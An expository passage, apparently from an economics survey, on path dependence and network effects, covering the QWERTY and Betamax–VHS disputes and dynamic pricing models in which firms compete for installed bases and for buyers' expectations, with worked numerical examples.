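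The argument also relies on buyers' foresight. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) say in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, that this foresight does not take a visionary. Newlyweds buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town, and in the 1980s people bought CD players while most recorded music was still on vinyl or tape. If a technology's payoff depends on how many people eventually use it, and buyers can see that a hundred will, they can all see that B is the better choice.

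This is less reassuring than it sounds, because buyers can know the whole table and still not know which outcome the others expect. With a hundred users, everyone choosing B would be stable and give each of them 34 points. Everyone choosing A would give each only 20, but it would also be stable, because a single person who switched to B would get 4. Arthur likewise found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

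Liebowitz and Margolis have a better reply about how often such cases arise. Arthur's example requires the option that is worse at first to improve faster, so that it would eventually become the better one. They argue that network effects alone would most likely help both rivals about equally, so the option that starts ahead would stay ahead. That narrows the range of markets in which a worse option can win, but it doesn't apply to a contest between equals, where one side still has to win.

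### Paul David and the answer to the critics

A 1985 article by the economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. By his account, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on the QWERTY layout first. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices used. David also cited evidence that a layout designed by August Dvorak in the 1930s was much faster.

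Liebowitz and Margolis challenged that evidence. Their encyclopedia article reports that Dvorak, as a naval officer, had supervised a Navy study that was supposed to show the merits of his keyboard. Their case against a large Dvorak advantage is strong, and Puffert accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it gains. But he points out that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY had won. They argued that makers of rival keyboards could have offered typing lessons with their machines, as a far-sighted sponsor would, but gave no evidence that the makers did so while QWERTY was taking over.

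David's main answer was that the critics had picked the wrong target. He argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. An accident may settle which side of the road people drive on without making anybody worse off, so path dependence isn't sufficient. Nor is it necessary, since in Arthur's example of the slow starter, the worse technology wins regardless of the order in which buyers arrive. Liebowitz and Margolis concede in a footnote that Arthur had said this about the example himself.

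Puffert reports that David also considered third-degree path dependence incoherent, and that he had argued as early as 1987 that lock-in may happen before anyone knows what the options are worth. Nobody could then profit from better knowledge, and the landowners would have no basis for their bids. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify such a case as second-degree path dependence, which they do not regard as a challenge to economics. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, a blog post about one of David's later essays, found his response to critics "surprisingly weak and tentative".

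Much of this dispute is about whether markets fail, which is a separate question from whether anyone can control who wins. Puffert notes that the three degrees of path dependence don't account for winners and losers. If two firms offer equally good products, society loses nothing whichever prevails, but one firm becomes rich and the other leaves the business. Liebowitz and Margolis would class this as first-degree path dependence and not pursue it further, though who wins is what matters to the two firms. Puffert thinks such firms do plan ahead, but that the result still depends on the path because their information and control are imperfect.

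### Where nobody can collect

The landowner's profit depends on owning the land. In Britain, the gains from better coal wagons were scattered among many parties, and the railways kept using small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society.

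People had seen the problem by 1915, when the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed carriages". But the mines owned many of the wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them at fixed rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. No single company could expect to recover the cost of the change, and it came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

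Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a sensible response to British conditions, and Liebowitz and Margolis cite her with approval. Scott answered that few customers benefited from small deliveries and that she took the divided ownership for granted when estimating the possible savings. Nobody has worked out whether reforming the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the trouble, so the case may not meet the strict test for avoidable lock-in. It still shows that people can foresee a better outcome for decades while nobody has a way to profit from it.

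Liebowitz and Margolis accept this limit outside markets. They think bad arrangements may last a long time where nobody owns the alternatives, or where the people who would gain from a change cannot make an enforceable deal with those in power. Their example is a despot whose subjects would all be richer without him but cannot sign a binding contract to buy him out.

An owner who cannot borrow is in a similar position, as in the contest between two sponsors. The less valuable site can also win the market when credit is expensive, because B's advantage in the contest for 100 firms comes entirely from the later firms. If ten firms arrive each year and the annual interest rate is 22% or more, A's payoffs have a higher present value than B's, even though B's total is 300 points larger.

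### Betamax against VHS

The contest between video-recorder formats that Liebowitz and Margolis used for their definitions also tests their argument. Each format had a sponsor that understood network effects and had money to spend. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives a detailed history of the contest.

Sony had worked with rivals on a common format before. In 1970 it agreed with Matsushita and JVC, a smaller company that Matsushita controlled, to make Sony's U-Matic the standard recorder for schools and other institutions, and the three firms licensed their video patents to one another. Sony was already considering a smaller machine that might have appealed to households, but its partners weren't ready to mass-produce it, so the U-Matic became a bulky compromise. Cusumano and colleagues report that this experience made Sony's engineers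 particularly reluctant to work with others on another standard.

Sony still wanted its home format to become the standard. Before it put Betamax on sale in April 1975, it offered the format to Matsushita and JVC and gave them technical details. The talks went on for more than a year. When the companies met in April 1976 to compare machines, JVC presented its own recorder, the VHS, and one of the Sony men called it a copy of Betamax. The main difference was the cassette. Sony's was the size of a paperback, which limited it to one hour of tape, while JVC's was larger and held two.

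In the United States, Sony had the market almost to itself for nearly two years. It signed up the television maker Zenith to sell Betamax machines under its own name, and also brought in Toshiba and Sanyo. But RCA, another big American television maker, had said publicly that a home recorder needed at least two hours of tape. Sony responded with a two-hour Betamax. RCA then asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game, which takes about three hours, and within six weeks Matsushita had one that could record for four. RCA launched the VHS machine in the summer of 1977 at $1,000. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

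Worldwide, Beta took 58% of sales in 1975–77 and fell behind in 1978. Its sales kept growing for six more years while its share shrank, and by 1984 VHS was outselling it four to one. (Picture quality probably did not decide the matter, since *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS in two tests and Beta in one, and found no difference in a fourth.)

Cusumano and colleagues grant that a chance lead would in theory have been enough to decide the contest between VHS and Sony's Betamax, but they attribute the lead that VHS gained to deliberate moves by the companies. Liebowitz and Margolis add that VHS won in the United States, Europe and Japan. This is weaker evidence against chance than it seems. If the three markets were independent and each format were equally likely to win, the same format would win all three one time in four. The markets were not independent, because many of the same manufacturers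 supplied all of them, so a shared result is even less surprising.

Liebowitz and Margolis think Sony misjudged what buyers wanted. Sony chose a small cassette that was easy to carry, but Betamax ran for one hour when VHS ran for two, then two against four, and later five against eight. Puffert suggests that the shorter playing time was a temporary handicap with lasting effects, since Betamax soon ran long enough to record a football game. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette was a permanent advantage, because at any given playing time the tape could run faster and give a better picture.

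Cusumano and colleagues put more weight on alliances. The market was too big for any one firm to supply. Japanese output of home recorders passed one million in 1978, three years after production began, and doubled every year until 1981, so output in 1981 was about eight times that of 1978. The users Sony had won in its first two years soon became a small part of the total. JVC was a small company with limited factories, but it assembled a group of firms that could match the selling power of Sony's group. Matsushita backed JVC with large-scale production and was willing to make machines for other brands. Akio Morita, Sony's president at the time, later called it a "mistake" that he and his chairman had not "worked harder to get more companies together" behind Betamax.

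The two explanations are hard to separate, because RCA chose VHS largely for its longer playing time. RCA became the most important American ally of Sony's rivals, and it then marketed the longer tape to American buyers. Chance mattered less here than in Arthur's model, although nobody could have been sure in 1976 that VHS would win. Film rental shops came in the 1980s, when VHS was already well ahead. They favoured the format that more people owned, and Cusumano and colleagues think Beta might otherwise have survived as a second format.

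Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated how the American market would have developed under different conditions. He found no irreversible tipping point and concluded that Sony's strategic moves interrupted the trend only temporarily. If he is right, Sony could not have locked the market in, however well it had used its head start.

Sony foresaw that a common standard would be valuable and acted on this before anyone else. It was wrong about how long people wanted to record, and it may have been wrong about what JVC and Matsushita would do with the details it gave them. Sony could have predicted the demand for longer playing time without special insight. RCA had publicly announced its view, and Matsushita had learned that playing time mattered when its earlier recorder, which used a thirty-minute tape, failed.

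## 1994 to 2026: far-sighted rivals who set prices again and again

Sony and JVC competed for years, and each could change its prices as its sales rose or fell. The earlier example of two far-sighted owners had only two buyers, so it cannot show whether a small lead grows or shrinks over a longer contest. Economists later built models with many buyers. Chance still affects every sale in these models, as in Arthur's random walk, but both firms set a new price before each sale and consider how it will affect all later sales.

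### What the next customer is worth

These models need a rule for what each firm expects the other to do, usually the Markov perfect equilibrium. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of the field, defines it by two requirements. Each firm's plan may depend only on facts that affect present or future profits, such as the size of each installed base, and each plan must be the firm's best reply to the other's. Past conduct therefore matters only through its effect on those facts, which rules out grudges and price agreements that rest on a threat to punish past cheating.

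A small example shows what such plans look like. A and B sell to three buyers, one after another, and the firm that makes at least two of the sales then receives a prize of 12 points. The prize stands for whatever a lead brings later, such as lower costs or loyal users. Production costs nothing. Each buyer's private taste is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8 points in favour of A to 8 points in favour of B. At equal prices each firm has a 50% chance of the sale, and every point by which A undercuts B adds one sixteenth to A's chance.

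Let V be the profit that a firm can expect from some point in the contest onwards, and let D be what winning the next sale adds to it:

D = V(after a win) − V(after a loss).

Write p for the firm's price and q for its chance of making the sale. Charging one point more brings in an extra point whenever the sale succeeds, which is worth q on average. It also lowers the chance of a sale by one sixteenth, and a sale is worth p + D. At the best price the gain equals the loss, so

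p = 16q − D.

The 16q is an ordinary mark-up, higher for a firm that is more likely to sell. The firm then cuts its price by the full value of winning the customer. When nothing is at stake, both firms charge 8 and earn an average of 4 points per buyer. When something is, and both firms follow the rule, A's chance of the sale is

q = ½ + (D for A − D for B) / 48.

Working backwards from the third buyer gives the whole plan:

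| Sales so far | Firm | Value of winning the next sale (D) | Price | Chance of the next sale | Expected profit from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | Either | 8 | 0 | 50% | 9 |
| 1–0 | Leader | 12 | 0 | 75% | 13 |
| 1–0 | Follower | 0 | 4 | 25% | 5 |
| 1–1 | Either | 12 | −4 | 50% | 4 |
| 2–0 | Leader | 0 | 8 | 50% | 16 |
| 2–0 | Follower | 0 | 8 | 50% | 4 |

The follower at 1–0 gains nothing by catching up. At 1–1 both firms cut their prices by the whole 12 points, so each can expect only 4, the same as a firm that has lost. The leader gets 16 if it wins now and 4 if the follower catches up. It therefore cuts its price by 12 points, while the follower doesn't cut at all.

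The firm that makes the first sale wins the prize with probability 7/8. If both firms ignored the future and charged 8 throughout, that probability would be 3/4. Chance in the first sale therefore matters more when both firms look ahead, but each firm still has only a 50% chance of winning before the contest starts.

### Why a lead grows, and why it sometimes shrinks

The leader values the next customer more than the follower does when

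(leader's V after winning − leader's V after losing) > (follower's V after winning − follower's V after losing).

Rearranging the terms turns this into a comparison of joint profits. The leader fights harder if the two firms together earn more after the leader wins than after the follower wins. In the example, joint profits are 16 + 4 = 20 at 2–0 and 4 + 4 = 8 at 1–1. Closely matched firms compete away each other's profits, so the leader has more to lose from a close contest than the follower has to gain.

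In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan study this force in industries where a firm's costs fall as it gains experience. In their model, two firms with somewhat different products set prices for a sequence of buyers whose tastes vary. They distinguish two kinds of self-reinforcing lead. Under "increasing dominance", the firm that is ahead is more likely to make the next sale, and under "increasing increasing dominance", that likelihood also rises as its lead grows. The model has a single Markov perfect equilibrium, and they give sufficient conditions for leads to reinforce themselves. They also construct cases in which neither kind of dominance holds, even though a firm needs only two sales to learn everything.

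A leader does not always gain from extending its lead. In a version of the three-buyer contest, one sale teaches a firm all there is to learn, and any firm with that knowledge gets 12 points at the end. At 1–0 the leader has already secured its 12 points. If it wins again, the follower will cut its price hard for the last buyer, and the leader can expect only 1 more point. If the follower catches up, neither firm has a reason to cut prices, and the leader can expect 4 more. So the leader is better off by 3 points if it loses the next sale, while the follower gains 7 by winning it and has a 71% chance of doing so.

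Existing customers can have the same effect. Farrell and Klemperer describe markets in which it's costly for customers to change supplier and each firm must charge everyone the same price. If a firm with 90 locked-in customers cuts its price by a point to attract ten new buyers, it loses a point on each of the 90 who would have stayed anyway. A firm with ten locked-in customers loses a point on only ten. The large firm therefore prefers to keep its price up, so large firms tend to lose market share to small ones.

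A threat of bankruptcy, by contrast, increases the leader's advantage. Cabral and Riordan add fixed costs that a firm can avoid by closing, and derive a theory of predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply because doing so may drive out its rival. Suppose that in the original three-buyer contest, a firm with no sales after two rounds has to close, and the survivor can charge the last buyer 16 points. The leader at 1–0 now gets 28 points if it wins the second buyer and still gets 4 if it loses. It pays that buyer more than 9 points to take its product, instead of charging nothing as before, and its chance of making the sale rises from 75% to 92%.

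### A market that never finally locks in

In all these examples, competition is close to an end point. *Dynamic Price Competition with Network Effects* (Cabral, 2008) instead models a market that continues forever. Two firms each own a network. In every round, the firms quote prices to one new buyer, who joins a network and stays in it for life. Members get a benefit each round that grows with the size of their network, and the firms also earn money from existing members. At the end of the round, one member chosen at random from across both networks dies.

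The buyers are also far-sighted, choosing a network based on how large they expect each one to be over their lifetime. Cabral notes that in several related models, buyers instead judge a network by its size on the day of purchase. In one of these, by Ulrich Doraszelski, Jiawei Chen and Joseph Harrington, firms also choose research spending and compatibility.

Cabral's firms set prices as in the three-buyer contest, charging a mark-up minus the value of winning the customer. In his computed example, this makes a firm's price U-shaped in the size of its network. A firm with a very small network has little to gain from one more member, so it does not cut its price much. A firm with a very large network would gain more, but it can charge a high mark-up because buyers want to join the network that most others use. Prices are lowest when the two networks are of similar size, because the gain from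 one more member is then large relative to the mark-up each firm can charge.

The larger network is more likely to win the next buyer, but it also has more members to lose. If the market has 100 members when a buyer arrives, a network with 60 of them expects to grow only if its chance of winning that buyer is above 60%, and a network with 95 needs a chance above 95%. So a lead can grow when the networks are close to equal, if network effects are strong enough, but it always tends to shrink when one firm has nearly all the members.

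In Cabral's computations, a network that contained the entire market would be worth either 0.1 or 0.2 points per round to each member. Buyers' one-off tastes for the two networks differ with a standard deviation of 1 point. When the value is 0.1, the larger network attracts more than half of the new buyers but not enough to replace its losses, so the market drifts back towards equal shares. When it is 0.2, small leads grow, and the shares are near 80% and 20% much of the time. Cabral contrasts this with Budd, Harris and Vickers's earlier model of a research race, in which a gap always tends to open between level rivals.

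A firm with 80% of the market will probably stay ahead for some time, because each round moves the market by at most one member and the lead tends to recover from small losses. But every new buyer might choose either network, so a long enough run of luck can always bring the smaller one back. The process is therefore ergodic in Arthur's sense, and over a very long period each firm is the larger one half of the time, whoever led at the beginning. Arthur's model produced permanent lock-in partly because its short-sighted buyers kept their purchases for good and their tastes had a fixed limit, whereas in Cabral's market members die and tastes have no limit.

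The buyers and firms in these computations look less far ahead than "far-sighted" suggests. Each values a payoff one round away at 90% of the same payoff now, and one 22 rounds away at about 10%, although the average member lives for 101 rounds. Most of the formal proofs hold only if buyers and firms give the future little weight or if the market has just two members. The published version, Cabral (2011), also examines when larger networks charge higher prices throughout, and applies the model to the fees that telephone companies charge for completing each other's calls.

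### More than one equilibrium

A model of this kind gives a forecast only if it has a single equilibrium, meaning one pair of plans that are best replies to each other. Cabral proves that it does when the future counts for little enough. He attributes this to buyers choosing one at a time, which removes much of the need to guess what others are about to do. He suspects that several equilibria may exist when people weigh the future nearly as much as the present, and that some would favour one firm merely because everyone believes it will do better.

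Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that in the wider class of dynamic games that economists fit to data, the same costs and tastes typically allow several equilibria. An outsider who knew every number in such a market would still have to find out which equilibrium the firms and buyers were in. Greater foresight does not obviously help, since in Cabral's model the weight given to the future may itself create the extra equilibria. A firm that could influence which equilibrium people expected would have an advantage that the pricing rule doesn't capture.

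Aguirregabiria and colleagues also include games in which firms hold biased beliefs about each other. Their general framework gives each firm its own discount factor, which determines how much it values later profits. Modellers can therefore choose whether to assume equal foresight.

### What the winner keeps

In the three-buyer contest, if each firm cuts its price by the value of winning the customer, the two firms together lose more revenue than the prize is worth. Without a prize, each firm would charge every buyer 8 and earn 12 points on average. With a prize of 12, each can expect 9 points, including its chance of the prize, because the price cuts reduce the firms' combined revenue by 18 points.

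Cabral and Riordan found the same thing for learning curves. Whenever a firm's chance of making the next sale rises with its lead, both firms would be better off if learning were impossible, although society gains from it. A cost saving that either firm would want for itself can reduce both firms' profits, because both know what a lead is worth and cut their prices to win it.

The three-buyer contest, whose firms start as equals, ended differently from the previous contest between two owners. There, B's owner gave up 5 points to earn 9 later, and A's owner could not match the offer because B had the better product coming. Farrell and Klemperer think the three-buyer result is less common in practice. They write that competition for early customers often fails to use up the later profits, particularly when buyers' expectations do not follow the quality of the offers. In their view, an established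 firm often has little reason to offer a better deal, since buyers will expect it to win anyway.

A seller may open with low prices even when it has no rival. Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2017), in *Strategic Dynamic Pricing with Network Effects*, studied such a seller, which announces all future prices in advance and keeps to them. Buyers can wait, and later buyers benefit from all earlier purchases. The seller's best prices never fall over time, because the prospect of a lower price would lead everyone to wait. In a large market they rise steadily, and faster if the network effect is stronger. If the seller can charge different groups different prices, it starts with the best offers to the groups whose purchases influence others most. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from early discounts alone whether a seller is trying to keep a competitor out.

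### When one firm plans further ahead than the other

Cabral gives both firms the same discount factor, so neither plans further ahead than the other. The three-buyer contest can show what happens without that assumption. In this version, A looks ahead to the end, as before, but B sets whatever price is best for the current sale and ignores the prize. B still correctly predicts the price A is about to charge.

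| How A sets prices | How B sets prices | A's chance of the prize | A's average profit | B's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the current sale only | For the current sale only | 50% | 18 | 18 |
| Looks ahead | For the current sale only | 74% | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| Looks ahead | Looks ahead after the first sale | 62.5% | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| Looks ahead | Looks ahead | 50% | 9 | 9 |
| Looks ahead | Always charges 8 | 85% | 20.2 | 9.6 |

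A has a predictable advantage if it looks ahead and B does not. Before the first sale, anyone who knew which firm looked ahead could give that firm a 74% chance of winning. Even if B ignores the prize for only one sale and then plans as well as A does, A wins five times in eight.

The size of this advantage depends more on the prize than on the number of sales. With five buyers and the same 12 points for the majority, A's chance against a short-sighted B is 73%, about the same as with three. If three buyers decide a prize of 24 points, it rises to 94%, because A is then willing to pay the last buyer enough to make a 1–1 contest certain. (With both firms looking ahead, a prize of 24 would make the first sale decide everything, and each would have an even chance of that sale.)

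But A earns less by looking ahead than it would if both firms ignored the future, 16 points instead of 18. A's low price is its best reply to what B charges. A earns less because B expects that low price and lowers its own to match. B would do better still if A did not know or care about the prize. If B's prices don't respond, as in the last row, A gets both a better chance and a higher profit.

So it matters whether the rival can tell how far ahead A is planning. If A plans in secret, the rival still charges the old price, at least for the first sale. The rival can then infer A's planning from its low price, unless it mistakes that price for a temporary discount or the result of lower costs. The same table shows that when both firms look ahead, the odds are even again and both firms are poorer. A's advantage in this contest therefore depends on how much better it plans than its rival, not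 on how good its planning is in absolute terms.

These figures come from one very simple contest, in which A knows the size of the prize, the spread of tastes and exactly how B thinks. They do not measure how much real firms differ in foresight.

### Subsidies with no final victory

All these firms accept losses now to earn profits later, but in some markets the later profits don't seem to come. *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization* (Chen, preprint, January 2026) gives the example of food delivery in China, where Meituan has 67% of the market and, together with Alibaba's Ele.me, about 95%. After JD.com entered in early 2025, a subsidy war cost an estimated 100 billion yuan in six months, and none of the three showed any sign of leaving or raising prices.

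Chen's explanation is that these companies earn money from the same customers elsewhere. Someone who orders lunch may later take out a loan from the same company, which can use the record of past orders to help judge whether the loan is safe. The company may then be willing to lose money on every lunch indefinitely, without planning to drive its rivals out.

Suppose both firms in the example earn 12 points elsewhere from each customer, and there is no prize for having the most customers. Under the pricing rule, each firm treats those 12 points as the value of winning the sale and charges 8 − 12 = −4, so both sell to everyone at 4 points below cost for as long as the market lasts. Each still makes an average of 4 points per buyer, the same as it would without the outside income, because the lower price passes all of that income on to the buyers.

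Chen also makes a stronger claim, based on a model, that does not seem to hold up. In the model, an entrant has outside income and an incumbent has none, and Chen concludes that both will subsidise customers permanently. But the model also fixes both firms' prices at cost before subsidies, so the incumbent can never earn a profit in this market and loses money whenever it pays a subsidy. Its best plan is to pay nothing and let its share fall. Chen argues that it must pay to survive, but survival is worth nothing to a firm that can never make money. The model's incumbent is also a poor match for Meituan, which by Chen's own account has a lending business. Chen describes the empirical support as preliminary.

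Outside income does give a firm an advantage if its rival has none. If only A earns an extra 12 points per customer, it wins each sale 75% of the time and at least two of three sales 84% of the time. That is a better chance than foresight alone gave it in the contest for a prize of 12 points. A doesn't need to plan beyond the current sale, and an outsider could predict the likely winner from the two firms' accounts.

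## 1986 to 2020: winning by shaping what adopters expect

A lower price may win no customers if customers care most about which service the others choose. Biglaiser and Crémer (2016), in *The value of incumbency for heterogeneous platforms*, give the example of an established service that charges 25 euros and a newcomer that charges 15. Suppose each user values being with all the others at 12 euros. A user who moves alone saves 10 euros but loses 12, so everyone stays if they expect the others to stay. If they expect the others to move, they all move and are each 10 euros better off. Both outcomes are stable, and prices alone do not determine which occurs.

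The focal option is the one that people expect others to choose when several outcomes are possible. Here it is the established service, so the newcomer would have to charge less than 13 euros to attract users who each expect to be its only user. *Incumbency advantage and its value* (Biglaiser, Calvano and Crémer, 2019) uses the term "incumbency advantage" when an established firm earns more than entrants offering equal or better terms.

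Focal status often comes from history. Farrell and Klemperer note that buyers' expectations may depend on past market shares rather than on who offers the better deal. *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2013; published 2020) gives the example of the iPhone 5, which drew two million advance orders within a day in 2012, before any apps could use its new features. BlackBerry's Q10 and Z10 phones had glowing reviews but sold poorly, and developers wrote few apps for them because they doubted the phones would attract users. Focal status could also come from quality. The paper mentions an earlier model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which buyers always coordinate on the highest-quality option, so past success does not influence what they expect.

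Biglaiser and Crémer assume that users are bad at coordinating and switch services only if they individually benefit. Those with the most to gain switch first, and each departure makes the new service more attractive to the rest. Suppose that 40% of users value having everyone on the same service at only 8 euros. They switch immediately because doing so saves them 10 euros. That leaves 60% of users on the old service and 40% on the new one. The remaining users value that difference at 2.40 euros, so they also switch to save 10. An entrant that can identify the least attached users may not need to change anyone else's expectations.

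### Announcements, rivals and guarantees

A firm can announce a product before it is ready to sell, to try to change what adopters expect. Economists have studied these advance announcements as a competitive tactic since 1986, and Farrell and Klemperer list them alongside penetration pricing.

Suppose four people need a machine, and each gains 3 points for every other person who has the same kind. Technology A is on sale today. Technology B is worth 5 points more but arrives next year. Two of the four can buy now or wait at a cost of 4 points each, and the other two buy next year. If the first two buy A, the later two get 9 points each by joining them and only 8 if they both buy B, so nobody buys B. If B's owner announces it before the first two buy, and both wait, all four choose B. The early buyers then get 5 + 9 − 4 = 10 points each, instead of the 9 they would get with A.

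Each early buyer should wait only if the other does, because one who waits alone gets at most 7. So each must believe the announcement and also expect the other to act on it. B's owner could make the same announcement with no product on the way. If both early buyers believed it, they would lose 4 points each, and A would lose a year of building up its installed base. B's owner would then find the trick harder to repeat.

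Inviting competitors is a more surprising way to raise expectations. *Network Externalities, Complementarities, and Invitations to Enter* (Economides, 1995) shows why the sole owner of a technology may want to license it to rivals for free. To illustrate the model, suppose the market price starts at 10, falls by 1 for each unit sold and rises by 0.9 for each unit people expect the whole industry to sell. Production costs nothing. The owner chooses its output first, its rivals follow, and in equilibrium expected sales equal actual sales.

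| Firms, including the owner | Price | Industry sales | Owner's sales | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 83 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 118 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 47.4 | 26.3 | 139 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 119 |

The owner does best with four competitors. It could not get the same result by announcing that it would sell 47 units itself, because if buyers believed the announcement, the owner would earn most by selling only 26. Buyers therefore have no reason to believe it. The four competitors make an expectation of 47 units credible by supplying the other 21.

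The owner would earn still more if it could make a binding promise to sell 50 units. The price would then be 5 and its profit 250, compared with 139 if it has to bring in rivals to be believed and 83 if it does neither. A commitment to low future prices would work the same way, but Farrell and Klemperer observe that ordinary contracts usually cover only the present sale between one seller and one user.

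Free licensing raises the owner's profit only when the network effect is strong. If each expected sale raised the price by 0.7 instead of 0.9, inviting even one rival would lower the owner's profit. Economides finds that an owner would pay its rivals to produce if network effects were very strong.

Economides's main example is IBM, which launched the Micro Channel, a new internal connection system for personal computers, in April 1987 and at first kept it to itself. Few other firms made compatible parts. In 1989 IBM announced that it would license the system for free. The example shows why an owner might open a standard, but not that opening one after two years works. Economides also mentions the view that Betamax might have survived if Sony had licensed it freely. This is less convincing because Sony did try to bring in other makers.

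Contracts can also deal with the coordination problem directly. The newcomer in the opening example could offer a contract at 15 euros that takes effect only if most other users sign as well. Signing is then safe, because a user stays where she is if the others refuse, and saves 10 euros and stays with the others if they accept. Or the newcomer could promise 3 euros to everyone who moves, payable only if most of the others stay behind. A user who moved alone would save 10 euros, lose 12 from being separated from the others, and receive 3. Moving is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, so everyone moves and the newcomer never has to pay the 3 euros.

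Farrell and Klemperer call such contingent contracts "theoretically promising but little used". One likely reason is that the incumbent can respond while the newcomer collects signatures, by cutting its price or making a better offer to the users whose signatures matter most.

### Paying one group and charging the other

An entrant can also get round unfavourable expectations if it can charge different users different prices. Many platforms (services that bring users together) serve two distinct groups, such as shops and cardholders. Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien analysed competition between such platforms in 2001 and 2003, including the strategy economists call "divide and conquer".

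Suppose each of two groups gains 10 points from being on the same platform as the other, and everyone expects the incumbent to win. The incumbent charges the first group p, which leaves that group with 10 − p. An entrant with an identical platform can pay the first group 10 − p, plus a little, to move. This makes up for everything the group loses, even if nobody else comes. The second group now has no one to meet on the old platform, so the entrant can charge it 10. The entrant's profit is

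10 − (10 − p) = p.

If p is 6, the entrant pays 4 and collects 10, for a profit of 6. If p is 1, its profit is 1. Expectations therefore protect the incumbent only while its prices stay low. The entrant can start with either group, so the incumbent cannot solve the problem by shifting its profit from one group to the other. In this symmetrical case, the incumbent can keep both groups only if its total profit is zero.

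An incumbent keeps some protection against entrants when its two groups gain unequal amounts from each other's presence. Suppose the first group gains 10 points from the second's presence, and the second gains only 6 from the first's. The incumbent can charge the first group 8 and pay the second 4, for a profit of 4. An entrant that began with the first group would have to pay it 2, and could then charge the second group no more than 2, because that group still receives 4 from the incumbent. An entrant that began with the second group would have to pay it 10 and could collect 10 from the first, so neither approach earns a profit. This fits a remark by Halaburda and colleagues that an entrant that has to divide and conquer is still at a disadvantage.

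The entrant's success depends largely on whether it can charge different groups different prices. If it had to offer the same price to a single large group whose members each gain 10 from being together, the incumbent could charge up to 10 and still keep everyone. The strategy also requires the entrant to pay before it earns, to know who belongs to which group, and to show the second group that the first has moved.

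### When a better entrant wins

All these tools could help an entrant whose product is no better than the incumbent's. Halaburda and colleagues ask how much better an entrant must be without them, when it has to charge everyone the same price. In their model, users are identical, and the benefit each gets from being on the same platform as the others exceeds the difference in quality between the platforms. In each round, two platforms set prices and all users join one of them, which becomes focal in the next round. Users consider only present payoffs because no single user can change which platform will be focal.

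Suppose being on the same platform as everyone else is worth 10 points, and platform A is focal. In a single round, A keeps the market unless platform B is more than 10 points better.

With two rounds, B can sell at a loss in the first to win both. Let B be 4 points better, and let both firms value a point in the next round at 0.9 points now. In the last round, A would earn 10 − 4 = 6 points per user if it were focal, and B would earn 10 + 4 = 14. In the first round, A will therefore price up to 5.4 points below cost, and B up to 12.6. Measured from A's basic quality, A's best offer is worth 10 + 5.4 = 15.4 to a user and B's is worth 4 + 12.6 = 16.6. B wins both rounds, although it would have lost if there had been only one. Its quality lead in the second round counts twice, as it did in the contest between two sponsors, because it raises what B would earn and lowers what A would earn.

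A longer contest helps B. The table shows how many points better B must be to take the market from A when everyone knows the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Next round counts for 25% | Next round counts for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

If the firms are patient and the contest is long, almost any improvement is enough. This agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis's view that a far-sighted owner can profit from rescuing the better option.

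But this holds only if the contest has a known last round. With no known end, Halaburda and colleagues find that B is certain to win only if its lead is greater than 10 × |1 − 2δ|, where δ is the value of a point in the next round. At δ = 0.25, B needs a lead of more than 5, and A is certain to keep the market if B's lead is smaller. At δ = 0.5, any lead is enough. At δ = 0.9, B needs a lead of more than 8, and if its lead is smaller, either platform may hold the market for good.

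The reason is that patient firms' expectations of each other can keep either one in the lead. Let B again be 4 points better, with δ = 0.9. Suppose everyone expects A to win the market back at once if it ever loses it. B then gains nothing by selling below cost to win users, so it never does, and A earns 6 points a round. The expectation is correct, because A would have to pay users 14 points to return but would then earn 6 in every later round, which is worth 54. If everyone instead expects B to fight back, that expectation is also correct, because B would pay 6 points to regain the market and then earn 14 a round. Both firms plan perfectly in both cases, and their costs, qualities and foresight don't determine which case occurs.

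This bears out Cabral's suspicion that a market may have several equilibria when firms care a lot about the future. An agent could hold such a market with the worse product, without selling below cost, if it could convince its rival beforehand that it would always return to compete.

The trap depends on users caring more about being on the same platform as other users than about the differences between the platforms. Halaburda and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier model by Matthew Mitchell and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in which tastes differ enough for prices to determine every user's choice. That model has a single equilibrium, and the better product wins in the long run.

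The trap also disappears if quality changes at random from round to round and varies widely enough. Suppose that B's lead in each round is equally likely to lie anywhere from −30 to +50 points, an average of 10, and that the company of other users is still worth 10 points. If the firms ignore the future, the focal firm keeps the market until its rival is more than 10 points better, and B has the market in about 67% of rounds. At δ = 0.9, the equations of Halaburda and colleagues imply that B keeps the market until A is 18 points better, while A loses it as soon as B is about 2 points better. B then has the market in about 80% of rounds. B competes harder because it expects to keep the market after winning it, and A has less to gain from winning.

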